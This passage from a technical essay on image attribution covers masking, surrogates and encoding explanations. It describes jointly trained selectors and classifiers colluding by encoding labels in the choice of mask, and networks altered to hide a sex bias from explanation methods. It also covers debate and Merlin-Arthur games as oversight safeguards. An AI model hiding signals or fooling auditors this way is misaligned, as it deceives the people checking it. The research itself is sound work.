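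A perfect inpainter would cause a different problem. The toy classifier from the beginning outputs "cat" if it receives the snout and at least one ear. Suppose we add a fourth patch with whiskers, which the classifier ignores. Suppose also that one photograph in ten shows a cat, every cat has all four features, and no other animal has any of them. The inpainter would then restore the other three patches from any visible one.

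| Patch | Score if hidden patches stay hidden | Score with perfect inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Snout | 0.667 | 0.225 |
| Left ear | 0.167 | 0.225 |
| Right ear | 0.167 | 0.225 |
| Whiskers | 0 | 0.225 |

With inpainting, *v* is 0.1 (the share of cats) when nothing is visible and 1 when at least one patch is visible, so the four patches share the remaining 0.9 equally. The whiskers, which the classifier never uses, get as much credit as the snout. A contest would have a similar problem, because every mask that shows at least one of the patches would be equally good.

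A second classifier that used only the whiskers would get the same scores. Frye and colleagues show that on-manifold Shapley values are identical for any two models that agree on the data. They also tested what the values describe when a model is good at its task. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. Then they trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and computed how much accuracy each answer added on average. These numbers matched the on-manifold values of the original forest. The values therefore showed which answers predict LSD use, which any good model would have to reflect, but little about how this particular forest worked.

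This helps an auditor detect a hidden dependence on sex. But if tumour tissue and the hospital's stamp always occur together, it hinders a developer who wants to know which of them a tumour detector responds to. Better inpainting can't help, because distinguishing two classifiers that agree on every natural picture requires a picture on which they disagree, and any such picture is off-manifold.

### Leaving patches out

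Some networks can process a partial image without filling in the hidden pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) typically cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token, that also encodes the patch's position. In each layer, the network updates every token with a weighted average of information from all of them. The weights, called attention, can be computed for any number of tokens, so we can drop the hidden patches. A convolutional network can't do this, because it slides small filters across the whole grid and needs a number at every point.

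Jain and colleagues found that a small ViT kept its original prediction on most pictures even with large parts missing, and that its wrong answers were usually related to the right one. They also retrained the ViT and a ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches removed. This helped the ResNet-50 a lot and hardly changed the ViT, so they concluded that ViTs don't need such training.

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) tested several ways of removing random patches from an image, measuring how far the ViT's output probabilities moved from those for the full image. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods kept the outputs close to the originals. As more patches were removed, the outputs of networks without extra training drifted away, even when the missing patches received no attention.

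The two teams used different networks and data, but how much of the image they hid probably matters most. Dropping tokens removes the misleading black squares, but a network that has always received 196 patches may still behave oddly when it receives ten. A contest would need to hide nearly all the patches, so Covert and colleagues' result is more relevant. *Explaining by Removing* had already discussed training with missing features as a remedy.

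### Training a surrogate on masked pictures

A surrogate is a second network that learns to predict the original network's output from part of the input. Covert and colleagues start from a copy of the classifier *f* and train it further. For each picture, they draw a number of visible patches between 0 and 196, choose that many at random and show only those to the surrogate *g*. The training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original network's output on the complete picture and the surrogate's output:

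$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Suppose two equally common pictures have the same visible patches, and *f* gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. The surrogate can't distinguish them, so it must output the same probability for both, and the average penalty is lowest at 0.6. In general, the best surrogate outputs the conditional expectation, which is the average of *f* over all pictures that fit the visible part, and training it doesn't require an inpainter.

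Frye and colleagues compared a surrogate with a generative model and with the off-manifold method of mixing features from different data points. They measured the squared difference between each method's estimate from partial input and the model's output on the full input. The last row shows results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Data | Mixing data points | Generative model | Surrogate |
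|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Age of abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

An error of zero is impossible because the visible part doesn't fully determine the output. For the drug data, Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436, and the surrogate nearly reached it. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many runs for equally precise Shapley values. But every new model needs its own surrogate, while one generative model works for all models trained on the same data.

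For hidden features, they used the value -1, which never occurred in their data. Covert and colleagues found that the way hidden patches are marked hardly matters once the network has trained with it. Their surrogates worked equally well whether they ignored the hidden patches or received zeros in their place. A pixel value can therefore represent "unknown" if the network has been trained to read it that way.

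This makes the surrogate the closest image counterpart to PI-50, the Connect Four agent that trained with up to half of the colours hidden. It also avoids the main problem of PI-100, which had no clear target when few colours were visible. When nothing is visible, the surrogate should output the average prediction over the dataset.

Unlike PI-50, the surrogate isn't the network being explained, so a contest may reflect the surrogate's behaviour instead of the deployed model's. One can check that the two agree on complete pictures, but not whether they agree for the same reasons. Redundancy makes this worse. If a classifier recognises pandas only by the bamboo, the surrogate has to learn to use the panda when the bamboo is hidden. It then attributes to the panda a prediction that the original network based on the bamboo.

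Training the classifier itself on masked images avoids the second network. Covert and colleagues tried this and got similar results when they compared attribution methods. This approach matches PI-50 more closely, but it only works if the model can still be trained.

### Models altered to mislead

Frye and colleagues hid their income-prediction network's dependence on sex by changing its behaviour mainly on unnatural inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues list similar demonstrations against gradient maps, LRP, LIME, DeepShap and Grad-CAM. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the change, because they use only natural inputs.

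A surrogate is largely protected from this, because its training uses the original model's outputs only on complete, natural pictures. For the same reason, it can't reveal any difference between two models that agree on those pictures. If the classifier has been trained on masked pictures and the explanation uses only such pictures, hiding a bias requires changing the model's behaviour on familiar inputs, which performance tests could detect.

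### How many masks there are

For a game position with 20 pieces, one could simply try every subset of colours. For photographs, this is out of the question:

| Features | Number of subsets | Time at a million runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 colours | 1.0 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 1 second |
| 42 colours | 4.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 51 days |
| 196 patches | 1.0 × 10<sup>59</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>45</sup> years |
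| 50,176 pixels | 3 × 10<sup>15,104</sup> | about 10<sup>15,091</sup> years |

Sampling avoids this problem for averages. With 196 patches, the 26,500 orders from the Connect Four experiment would take about 5 million runs, compared with 1.3 billion for single pixels. In practice, fewer can be enough. Covert and colleagues used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear function to the outputs for many random masks. An efficient version needed 300,000 to 1.2 million runs per picture, which took between half an hour and two hours.

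To save this time, they trained another network to output the Shapley values directly. It takes about 10 milliseconds per picture and is about as accurate as 120,000 runs of ordinary KernelSHAP. Its scores correlated at nearly 0.8 with the fully converged ones. Training took 19 hours for ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and 60 hours for MURA, a collection of bone X-rays.

Sampling is much less useful for finding the best mask, because one set of patches may be far better than the average and random draws will almost never find it. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> ways to show ten patches out of 196, and trying them all at a million per second would take nearly 600 years.

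The number of possible masks also limits what a surrogate can learn. A Connect Four board with 20 pieces has only 184,756 masks that hide exactly ten colours, and random training can cover these fairly well. For ImageNette, Covert and colleagues trained the surrogate on 9,469 pictures for 50 rounds. With one mask per picture in each round, the surrogate sees about 470,000 masks, a negligible share of the 10<sup>59</sup> possible masks, so it has to generalise to the rest.

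Random masks are also scattered, while attribution methods often highlight connected regions. A random mask of nine patches forms a solid three-by-three block about once in seven trillion draws, so such a block may be unfamiliar even to a network trained on random masks. Covert and colleagues checked their surrogates only on random masks. Contest designers should include blocks in both the training and the checks, but choose them independently of the picture, since otherwise the shape of the mask could itself reveal the class.

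### How much a good choice of patches is worth

A surrogate lets researchers measure the value of a good mask without black squares distorting the result. Covert and colleagues revealed or removed patches in order of their scores and recorded the surrogate's probability for the right class, averaged over the whole process. A better method produces a higher average when patches are revealed and a lower one when they are removed. ViT Shapley is their own method, and RISE scores patches by averaging the outputs over many random masks.

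| Ranking | ImageNette, revealing | ImageNette, removing | MURA, revealing | MURA, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Random | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

ViT Shapley has an advantage because it learned from the same surrogate that scores the test. The row for random rankings matters more for a contest. On ImageNette, revealing patches in a random order gives 0.951, so even the best ranking gains only 0.034. When patches are removed instead, the best ranking beats the random one by 0.260. This difference is expected with redundant inputs, because a few patches from almost anywhere are enough to recognise the object, but hiding it requires removing every useful clue. A contest in which maskers hide patches from the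 opposing player might therefore separate the methods better than one in which they show patches to their own player. These figures average over every stage from an empty picture to a complete one, so the gap for revealing could be larger when very few patches are visible.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use token dropping without extra training. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes it as free of missingness bias and gives examples in which ViTs classify a masked image correctly while ResNet-50 gets it wrong. These examples support the method for moderate masks, but they don't show what happens when nearly the whole image is missing.

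For models that can't be retrained, Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that requires much less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and transforms only its class scores *z* into *Wz* + *b*. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are fitted so that the corrected answer for a masked picture matches the network's answer for the complete one. With two classes, there are six numbers to learn. The fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Because the bias from masking grows as more of the picture is hidden, they recommend a separate correction for each masking level, and they tested levels up to 15/16 of the picture.

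They measured the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class with and without masks. MCal often reduced it more than retraining did, although retraining did better on the brain scans. But a network could score well on this measure without using the picture. If half the scans show tumours, a network that answers "tumour" at random half the time has a bias of zero. The team's other results are therefore more convincing. MCal also improved accuracy at every level of masking, and it led to better LIME and SHAP rankings on the brain scans.

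MCal receives only the class scores, so it can't tell a tumour from healthy tissue if masking has given them the same scores. A surrogate receives the visible patches and can learn to use them better. For a contest with heavy masking, the best-supported choice is therefore a ViT that ignores hidden patches and was trained at the contest's masking levels. Ideally, this is the model being explained. A surrogate is the second choice, and MCal is the option for models that can't be retrained or copied.

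## When the choice of mask becomes a message

A masked picture conveys both the values of the visible pixels and the masker's choice of which pixels to show. Suppose a masker always shows a patch from the left half of pictures of cats and from the right half of pictures of dogs. A player can then use this rule to name the animal correctly every time without using the contents of the patch, even though the mask explains nothing.

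### How much information a mask can carry

There are 184,756 ways to show ten colours out of 20, so the choice of mask alone can carry up to 17.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 184,756). Naming one of the seven columns in Connect Four takes only 2.8 bits.

| What the mask shows | Possible masks | Capacity in bits | Bits needed for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 colours | 184,756 | 17.5 | 2.8 (7 columns) |
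| 98 of 196 patches | 6 × 10<sup>57</sup> | 192 | 10 (1,000 classes) |
| 10 of 196 patches | 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 54 | 10 (1,000 classes) |
| 2 of 196 patches | 19,110 | 14.2 | 10 (1,000 classes) |
| 1 of 784 pixels | 784 | 9.6 | 3.3 (10 digits) |

Hiding more of the picture doesn't stop the choice of mask from revealing the class, since the positions of two visible patches are enough to identify any of 1,000 classes.

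These capacities are upper limits, and a masker can use them only if the player knows the code. PI-50 had no chance to learn one, because the hidden colours in its training were a random choice that had nothing to do with the best move. If *S* is the set of visible features, *a* their values and *y* the right answer, then under such training

$$P(y \mid x_S = a,\ S \text{ chosen}) = P(y \mid x_S = a)$$

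The pattern of which pieces had visible colours gave the agent no information beyond the colours themselves, so the agent had no reason to respond to it. If a masker chose pieces to signal a column, PI-50 would not respond to the signal, and the masker would have used its limited budget on unhelpful colours.

When a player and its masker train together, training rewards them both for using the choice of mask as a code for the answer. If the masker happens to choose one pattern more often for one answer, the player scores better by responding to that pattern, and the masker then scores better by using it more consistently. Games between selectors and classifiers therefore need safeguards against collusion.

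### A bird's head made of background

A network can also respond to the shape of a mask without having learned a code, because image classifiers recognise shapes. The bird's head mentioned earlier is an example. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) introduced the method that produced it, rate-distortion explanation.

*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) describes the idea with two people. Alice has a picture that a network classifies as "monkey", and Bob has the network but not the picture. Alice may send Bob a limited number of pixels. Bob fills in the rest with random values and runs the network. To get the answer "monkey" again, Alice should send the pixels that mattered most for that classification.

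In mathematical terms, *s* assigns each pixel a number between 0 (random) and 1 (kept), Φ is the network's output for the class, and *n* is random noise. The method looks for the *s* with the smallest distortion:

$$D(s) = \mathbb{E}_n\Bigl[\bigl(\Phi(x) - \Phi(s\odot x + (1-s)\odot n)\bigr)^2\Bigr], \qquad \sum_i s_i \le k$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The limit *k* on the sum of the mask values is called the "rate". Even approximating the best mask is hard, so the team used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to find a good one.

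They evaluated the maps with a version of pixel-flipping that keeps more and more of the top-ranked pixels, randomises the rest and records the distortion. The method minimises nearly the same quantity, so it should do well, and it clearly beat LRP, LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods on handwritten digits and photographs. A mask optimised for one *k* did worse at others, so they also averaged the masks for many values of *k*. On the digits, they also optimised the order of the pixels for the average distortion over all values of *k*, and this variant got the best score.

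Wäldchen and colleagues reprinted the masks for one photograph of a bird. The masks from four variants of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm each show a bird's head that isn't in the photograph, while a simple sensitivity map does not. They call these four masks "superstimuli", a term for artificial signals that trigger a stronger response than natural ones.

The outline of a mask stands out against such noise, so a mask can select dark pixels in the shape of a head. Every visible pixel has its true colour, but the head's outline comes from the mask. The test can't detect this because it also surrounds the visible pixels with noise.

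Conditional filling should prevent this by continuing the dark surface beyond the mask. Macdonald and colleagues nevertheless chose noise that doesn't depend on the picture, because they thought a fill adapted to the data could be "detrimental for uncovering the reasoning of a classifier". Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) also avoid inpainting in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, because they reason that a mask can delete a relevant part of the picture if the inpainter puts it back.

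Another approach is to restrict the masks. According to Kolek and colleagues, Fong and Vedaldi were the first to notice such artefacts and responded by making their masks smooth. But a smooth mask can't separate a fine pattern that the classifier uses from irrelevant details next to it. Kolek and colleagues break the picture down into shearlets, small building blocks with a position, a size and a direction, and mask these instead of pixels. They prove that such a mask can't create a new edge in an idealised picture with infinitely fine resolution. They also propose a "hallucination score", which measures how many edges an explanation contains that the original picture lacks.

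The theorem doesn't rule out every false figure, because a mask could still delete most of the edges in a tangle of branches and keep those that happen to outline a head. Restricting masks also does little to prevent a learned code, since even on a coarse grid of 49 patches, the choice of which 24 to show can carry about 46 bits.

### Explanations that encode the prediction

Learned codes appear in practice. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and chooses which features to show, and a predictor predicts the class from only those features. A penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of visible features small. These methods are fast because the trained selector can explain a new input in a single step.

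Suppose the inputs are handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and hidden pixels have a special value that no real pixel has. The top row is nearly always black. The selector could recognise the digit and reveal the first pixel of the top row for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on. The predictor could then identify the digit from the position of the one black pixel it receives. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selector under such a penalty reveals at most one feature.

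To detect such codes, they propose an evaluator called EVAL-X. It is a separate network *q* that learns to predict the class from random masks *r*, in which each feature is visible with a probability of one half:

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q(y \mid x_r)\bigr]$$

Because these masks don't depend on the picture, EVAL-X, like PI-50, can't learn a code. The same team built REAL-X, whose selector trains with a predictor of this kind. BASE-X is a control version in which both networks train together. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits, where a network that received complete images reached 97.8 per cent.

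| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X revealed a single pixel per image. Its own predictor was right 96 per cent of the time, but EVAL-X did little better than guessing. BASE-X apparently encoded some 1s and 7s by showing few pixels or none, so even an empty mask can help encode the label.

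The comparison favours REAL-X, because its predictor has the same training objective as EVAL-X. The researchers also chose the setting with the fewest visible features that still kept a method's accuracy close to that of the full network, which favours masks that work as codes. EVAL-X has a weakness when very few pixels are visible. Its random training masks show about 392 of the 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14, so it practically never trained on an image with one visible pixel. For a contest with heavy masking, it would be better to train the evaluator with masks whose number of visible patches is drawn at random first, as Covert and colleagues did for their surrogate.

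The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75 per cent with its own predictor to 54 per cent with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3 to 51.7 per cent. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

Training a new evaluator on each method's masks would not expose the code because, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out, the new network can learn it too.

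### What EVAL-X misses

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea of a code into a definition. Let *e*(*x*) be the set of features that a method shows for the input *x*. The method encodes if, for some explanations that actually occur,

$$P\bigl(y \mid x_S = a,\ e(x) = S\bigr) \neq P(y \mid x_S = a)$$

In other words, someone who knows how the method chooses can learn more about the answer than the visible values reveal.

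One of the paper's examples amounts to three fair coins, A, B and C. If C lands heads, the label matches A with a probability of 0.9. If C lands tails, it matches B with the same probability. A method shows A when C is heads and B when C is tails, but never shows C. If it shows that A is heads, anyone who knows the method can infer that C is heads too, so the label is heads with a probability of 0.9. From the value of A alone, the probability is only 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if C is heads) and 0.5 (if C is tails). The method therefore encodes, because its choice of coin reveals C.

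EVAL-X would correctly output 0.7, since its prediction doesn't account for how the method chooses what to show. Its average log-probability for the true label is -0.44, where higher is better. Showing C and the coin that counts would score -0.33. A method that always shows only C would score -0.69, even though it encodes nothing, so EVAL-X ranks it below the encoding method.

Accuracy is even less informative. An evaluator that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the answer indicated by the visible coin will still choose that answer, and it will be right 90 per cent of the time, the same as if it saw all three coins. A contest scored by accuracy would therefore not penalise the masker for hiding C. The Connect Four tournament would penalise this somewhat, because PI-50 samples its moves from its probabilities. A player that sampled its answer this way would be right 66 per cent of the time with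 one coin visible, compared with 82 per cent if it also saw C.

Features like C, which determine which other features matter, are easy to omit. In simulated data with one such feature, Jethani and colleagues found that the jointly trained methods selected it in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases, while REAL-X always did. But Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X also omits such a feature when it can select only one. They built pictures from four patches, two with a colour and two with an animal. If the colour was blue, the label came from the upper animal, and if it was red, from the lower one. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always showed the animal that determined the label and never the colour.

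A masker can also encode its answer without a private code. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a method could infer from "not great" that the review is negative and then show only "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a negative review but describes the day. An evaluator trained on random masks would still classify the review as negative, because the message relies on the ordinary meaning of the word. In Connect Four, Frank-Wolfe similarly chose colours that suggested the right move for the wrong reason. Training on random masks therefore prevents arbitrary codes, but it doesn't force a masker to show what the network used.

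Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is 20 times the estimated information about the label that the choice of features adds to their values. The table gives both scores for the pictures with four patches, where guessing would score -0.69.

| What the method shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | No | -0.34 | -0.38 |
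| Always the lower animal | No | -0.61 | -0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | Yes | -0.41 | -0.87 |
| The patch that best suggests the label | Yes | -0.41 | -1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | -0.69 | -5.95 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to the complete explanation, but it scores two of the encoding methods above the one that always shows the lower animal. STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding methods last. The paper proves that a large enough penalty will always put a given encoding method below a given non-encoding one, but the required size depends on the two methods, so a fixed factor of 20 does not guarantee this order in general. It is also debatable whether this order is always desirable, since a strict enough penalty would rank a method that always shows the same empty corner, and so encodes nothing, above a useful map with a slight leak.

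Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) report in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that two simple encoding schemes achieve optimal EVAL-X scores. This is probably consistent with a theorem by Puli and colleagues that no explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score encodes, because the theorem is about log-probabilities, whereas the original EVAL-X metrics are accuracy and a related ranking measure. As the coin example shows, an encoding method can reach the best possible accuracy without reaching the best log-probability.

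### Maps optimised for the test

Some recent methods directly optimise the usual test scores, insertion and deletion. These are the same kind of averages that Covert and colleagues computed while revealing or removing patches, but they are computed with the ordinary classifier instead of a surrogate, and the hidden pixels are blanked or blurred.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network called AHA to produce such maps. Sorting pixels changes their ranks in jumps, which gives no useful gradient. During training, each region therefore belongs partly to several ranks, so the training signal can pass from the classifier's output back to the map. The classifier doesn't change, so the two networks can't develop a code together, but AHA can still learn which masks the classifier reacts to most strongly.

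Schinagl and colleagues warn that a network trained on single pixels could exploit the classifier's weaknesses. They therefore rank square regions between 8 and 32 pixels wide, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks in the map. These measures make it harder to draw fine shapes like the bird's head. For a new picture, AHA can also run a few extra optimisation steps on the same scores.

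The table gives results for 50,000 ImageNet pictures and one vision transformer, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills. TIS and ViT-CX score patches by removing or masking them, and MDA optimises the test scores separately for each picture. The last two columns come from a different test, which darkens each pixel according to its score in the map. These columns show the average drop in the classifier's confidence and the share of pictures for which confidence rises.

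| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Confidence rises (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| AHA, three extra steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5% | 43.5% |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.3% |

AHA with three extra steps scores best on insertion and deletion, the two measures it optimises, and takes about half a second per picture, less than half as long as TIS. TIS does better on the other two measures, and MDA, which also optimises insertion and deletion, does worst of the five methods on both. This may be partly because the darkening test depends on the exact values in the map, while insertion and deletion depend only on their order. With a second transformer that uses larger patches, AHA had the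 smallest average drop, so its advantage carries over in some cases.

Schinagl and colleagues respond to the suspicion of overfitting with three further tests, which they say confirm that the gains are "not mere artefacts of the optimization objective". Two of them, MAS and ROAD, also alter the picture and measure the classifier's response, so they are related to the scores that AHA optimises. The third is more independent because it compares the maps with the outlines of objects. However, AHA builds on DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network, so the sharp outlines in AHA's maps may come from what DINOv3 learned about objects rather than from what the classifier used. The team acknowledges that insertion and deletion are only proxies for explanation quality and depend on the fill.

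*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that searches for the best mask of a fixed size. TRACE typically divides a picture into 64 regions and draws many random masks with exactly *k* visible regions. It keeps the masks that give the target answer the highest probability, makes their regions more likely to be visible in the next round, and repeats. Unlike choosing regions step by step, this can find regions that are useful only in combination. In the paper's main example, starting from a TRACE mask raises the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

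As evidence beyond the insertion curve, Gu and colleagues used TRACE masks to correct two models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes report objects that aren't there. A single mask corrected 94 per cent of the cases for one model and 96 per cent for the other. That is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the masks explain the original mistakes. TRACE selects masks by their effect on the model's answer, and a yes-or-no answer can also flip because the masked picture is unfamiliar to the model. Testing random masks of the same size would show how often that happens.

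Another experiment by Hsia and colleagues shows most clearly how little a high score can mean. They used text classifiers and two scores similar to insertion and deletion, whose sum can't exceed 1. They added a detector that recognises whether the input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. The classifier gave the same answers as before for complete texts, but for the other two types of input it gave whatever answer would raise the scores. On film reviews, its accuracy and its explanations stayed the same, but the combined score for LIME rose from 0.37 to 0.82. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.77, more than twice LIME's original score.

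AHA and TRACE don't alter the classifier, so their scores show that their masks strongly affect it under the chosen fill. The effect could come from the visible pixels or from the way an ordinary classifier reacts to black, grey or blurred areas, and the scores can't distinguish the two. Evaluating the same maps with a surrogate trained on random masks could test this. If AHA's lead over TIS shrank under the surrogate, some of that lead probably came from the classifier's reaction to the fill.

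## Games on images between selectors and a classifier

Researchers have built several games in which a selector reveals parts of an image and a classifier names what is in it. Training the classifier on random masks prevents the two from agreeing on a code. The later games include another safeguard, an opponent that also chooses masks and benefits from any code it can exploit.

### Peekaboom and ClickMe

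In the first of these games, both the selector and the classifier were people. *Peekaboom* (von Ahn, Liu and Blum, 2006) paired visitors to a website. One player, Boom, received a picture and a word such as "cow", while the other, Peek, started with a blank screen. Each click by Boom revealed a circle of the picture with a radius of 20 pixels. Both players earned points when Peek typed the word, so Boom had a reason to reveal only what Peek needed.

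Partners who knew each other could have cheated by exchanging the words in a chat. To prevent this, the designers paired waiting players at random every ten seconds, kept people with similar IP addresses apart, and included test pictures with known answers. They also combined the results of several pairs for each picture. Random pairing limits collusion between players, roughly as random masks limit it between a selector and a classifier.

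*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) describes a similar game, Clicktionary, in which a teacher revealed squares of 18 by 18 pixels to a student, who had to guess the object. ClickMe replaced the student with a neural network. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) reports 472,946 ClickMe maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. The researchers used every map, whether or not the network had recognised the object in time, so the maps record what people consider informative.

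*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared these maps with the importance maps of neural networks, and found that those of more accurate networks tended to match the human maps less closely, possibly because these networks use evidence people ignore, such as the bamboo around a panda. A faithful saliency map for such a network should then differ from the human map, so ClickMe can't serve as ground truth for attribution methods.

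### A debate about a handwritten digit

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used machines for every role and added an opponent. Two agents see a handwritten digit, claim different answers, and take turns revealing single pixels to a judge. The judge is a classifier that has learned to recognise digits from a few random non-black pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4 per cent with six random pixels and 88.9 per cent with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, its accuracy was 48.2 per cent when they were random and 85.2 per cent when they came from a debate.

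An agent can mislead the judge only by choosing which of the image's real pixels to reveal. To pass off a 7 as a 1, for example, it might reveal part of the long stroke, and its opponent could respond with part of the top bar. Some of the improvement may come from the rules, since the judge chooses between the two claimed digits instead of all ten.

Irving and colleagues wanted a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their human judges, and the experiment with digits was only a first test. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier.

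The judge in the digit experiment had learned from random pixels, so it shared no code with either agent. If a judge trains together with one of the agents, the two can still develop a code despite an opponent. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with pairs of numbers. One class contains (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and the other contains (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on. Except at the ends of the series, every number occurs once in each class, so knowing one number doesn't help to identify the class.

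Suppose the honest agent always reveals the smaller number, and the judge chooses the pair with the largest sum that fits. For (3, 4), the agent reveals 3, which fits (3, 4) and (3, 2), and the judge correctly chooses (3, 4). For (3, 2), the agent reveals 2, which fits (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the judge correctly chooses (3, 2). The opponent can only repeat the same number or reveal the other one, which would identify the pair. This code works because the judge receives both agents' selections together.

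### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

In the Merlin-Arthur classifier (Wäldchen et al., 2024), the judge assesses each selection separately. The name comes from a protocol in complexity theory in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover, Merlin, tries to convince a verifier, Arthur. In the classifier, Arthur is the judge, a neural network that classifies partial images. Two selectors receive the complete image, and each chooses up to *k* pixels. Merlin tries to help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana tries to make Arthur choose a wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't show which selector chose the pixels, and Arthur may answer "Don't know". An earlier game for texts (Chang, Zhang, Yu and Jaakkola, 2019) already had an adversarial selector, but its theory assumed that features occur independently.

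Wäldchen and colleagues explain Morgana's role with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky are equally common in both classes, so neither indicates the class. Without Morgana, Merlin could show the sea in every picture of a boat and the sky in every picture of an island, and Arthur would always be right. Morgana can exploit this code by showing the sky in a picture of a boat, which Arthur would classify as an island. Arthur does best to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat or the island itself.

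The training objective rewards this behaviour. Let *A*(*z*)<sub>c</sub> be the probability that Arthur assigns to the right class after receiving the selection *z*, and *A*(*z*)<sub>0</sub> the probability of "Don't know". The losses for Merlin's selection *z* and Morgana's selection *ẑ* are

$$L_{\text{Merlin}} = -\log A(z)_c, \qquad L_{\text{Morgana}} = -\log\bigl(A(\hat z)_c + A(\hat z)_0\bigr)$$

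(The paper misplaces a bracket in the second formula, but its text makes the meaning clear.) Merlin minimises the first loss and Morgana maximises the second. Arthur minimises a weighted sum of the two, (1 − γ)*L*<sub>Merlin</sub> + γ*L*<sub>Morgana</sub>.

Suppose the picture shows a boat, and Arthur assigns 0.1 to "boat", 0.6 to "island" and 0.3 to "Don't know". If Morgana made the selection, the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.9, and it would fall to zero if Arthur moved the 0.6 from "island" to "Don't know". If Merlin made the selection, the loss is about 2.3 in both cases. Choosing "Don't know" over a wrong class therefore lowers Arthur's loss with Morgana but not with Merlin. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5, which gives the Morgana loss more weight.

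Two success rates describe the trained system. Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class given Merlin's selection, and soundness is how often he avoids naming a wrong class given Morgana's. Neither is very informative alone, since an Arthur that always answered "Don't know" would have perfect soundness and zero completeness.

### Fish and fruit

The game is meant to make Merlin's selections informative about the class. Wäldchen and colleagues measure how informative a selection is by its precision, which is the probability that another picture containing the same selection belongs to the same class. With two equally common classes, the sea has a precision of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. An average precision of 0.9 would mean that the selections provide at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the class.

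Precision is hard to measure on photographs because two of them rarely contain the same group of pixels. Completeness and soundness are easy to measure on a test set, but high values don't guarantee high precision. The paper illustrates this with 14 pictures of six different fish and six different fruits:

| Class | Six pictures | Seventh picture |
|---|---|---|
| One fish or many fruits | One fish each | All six fruits |
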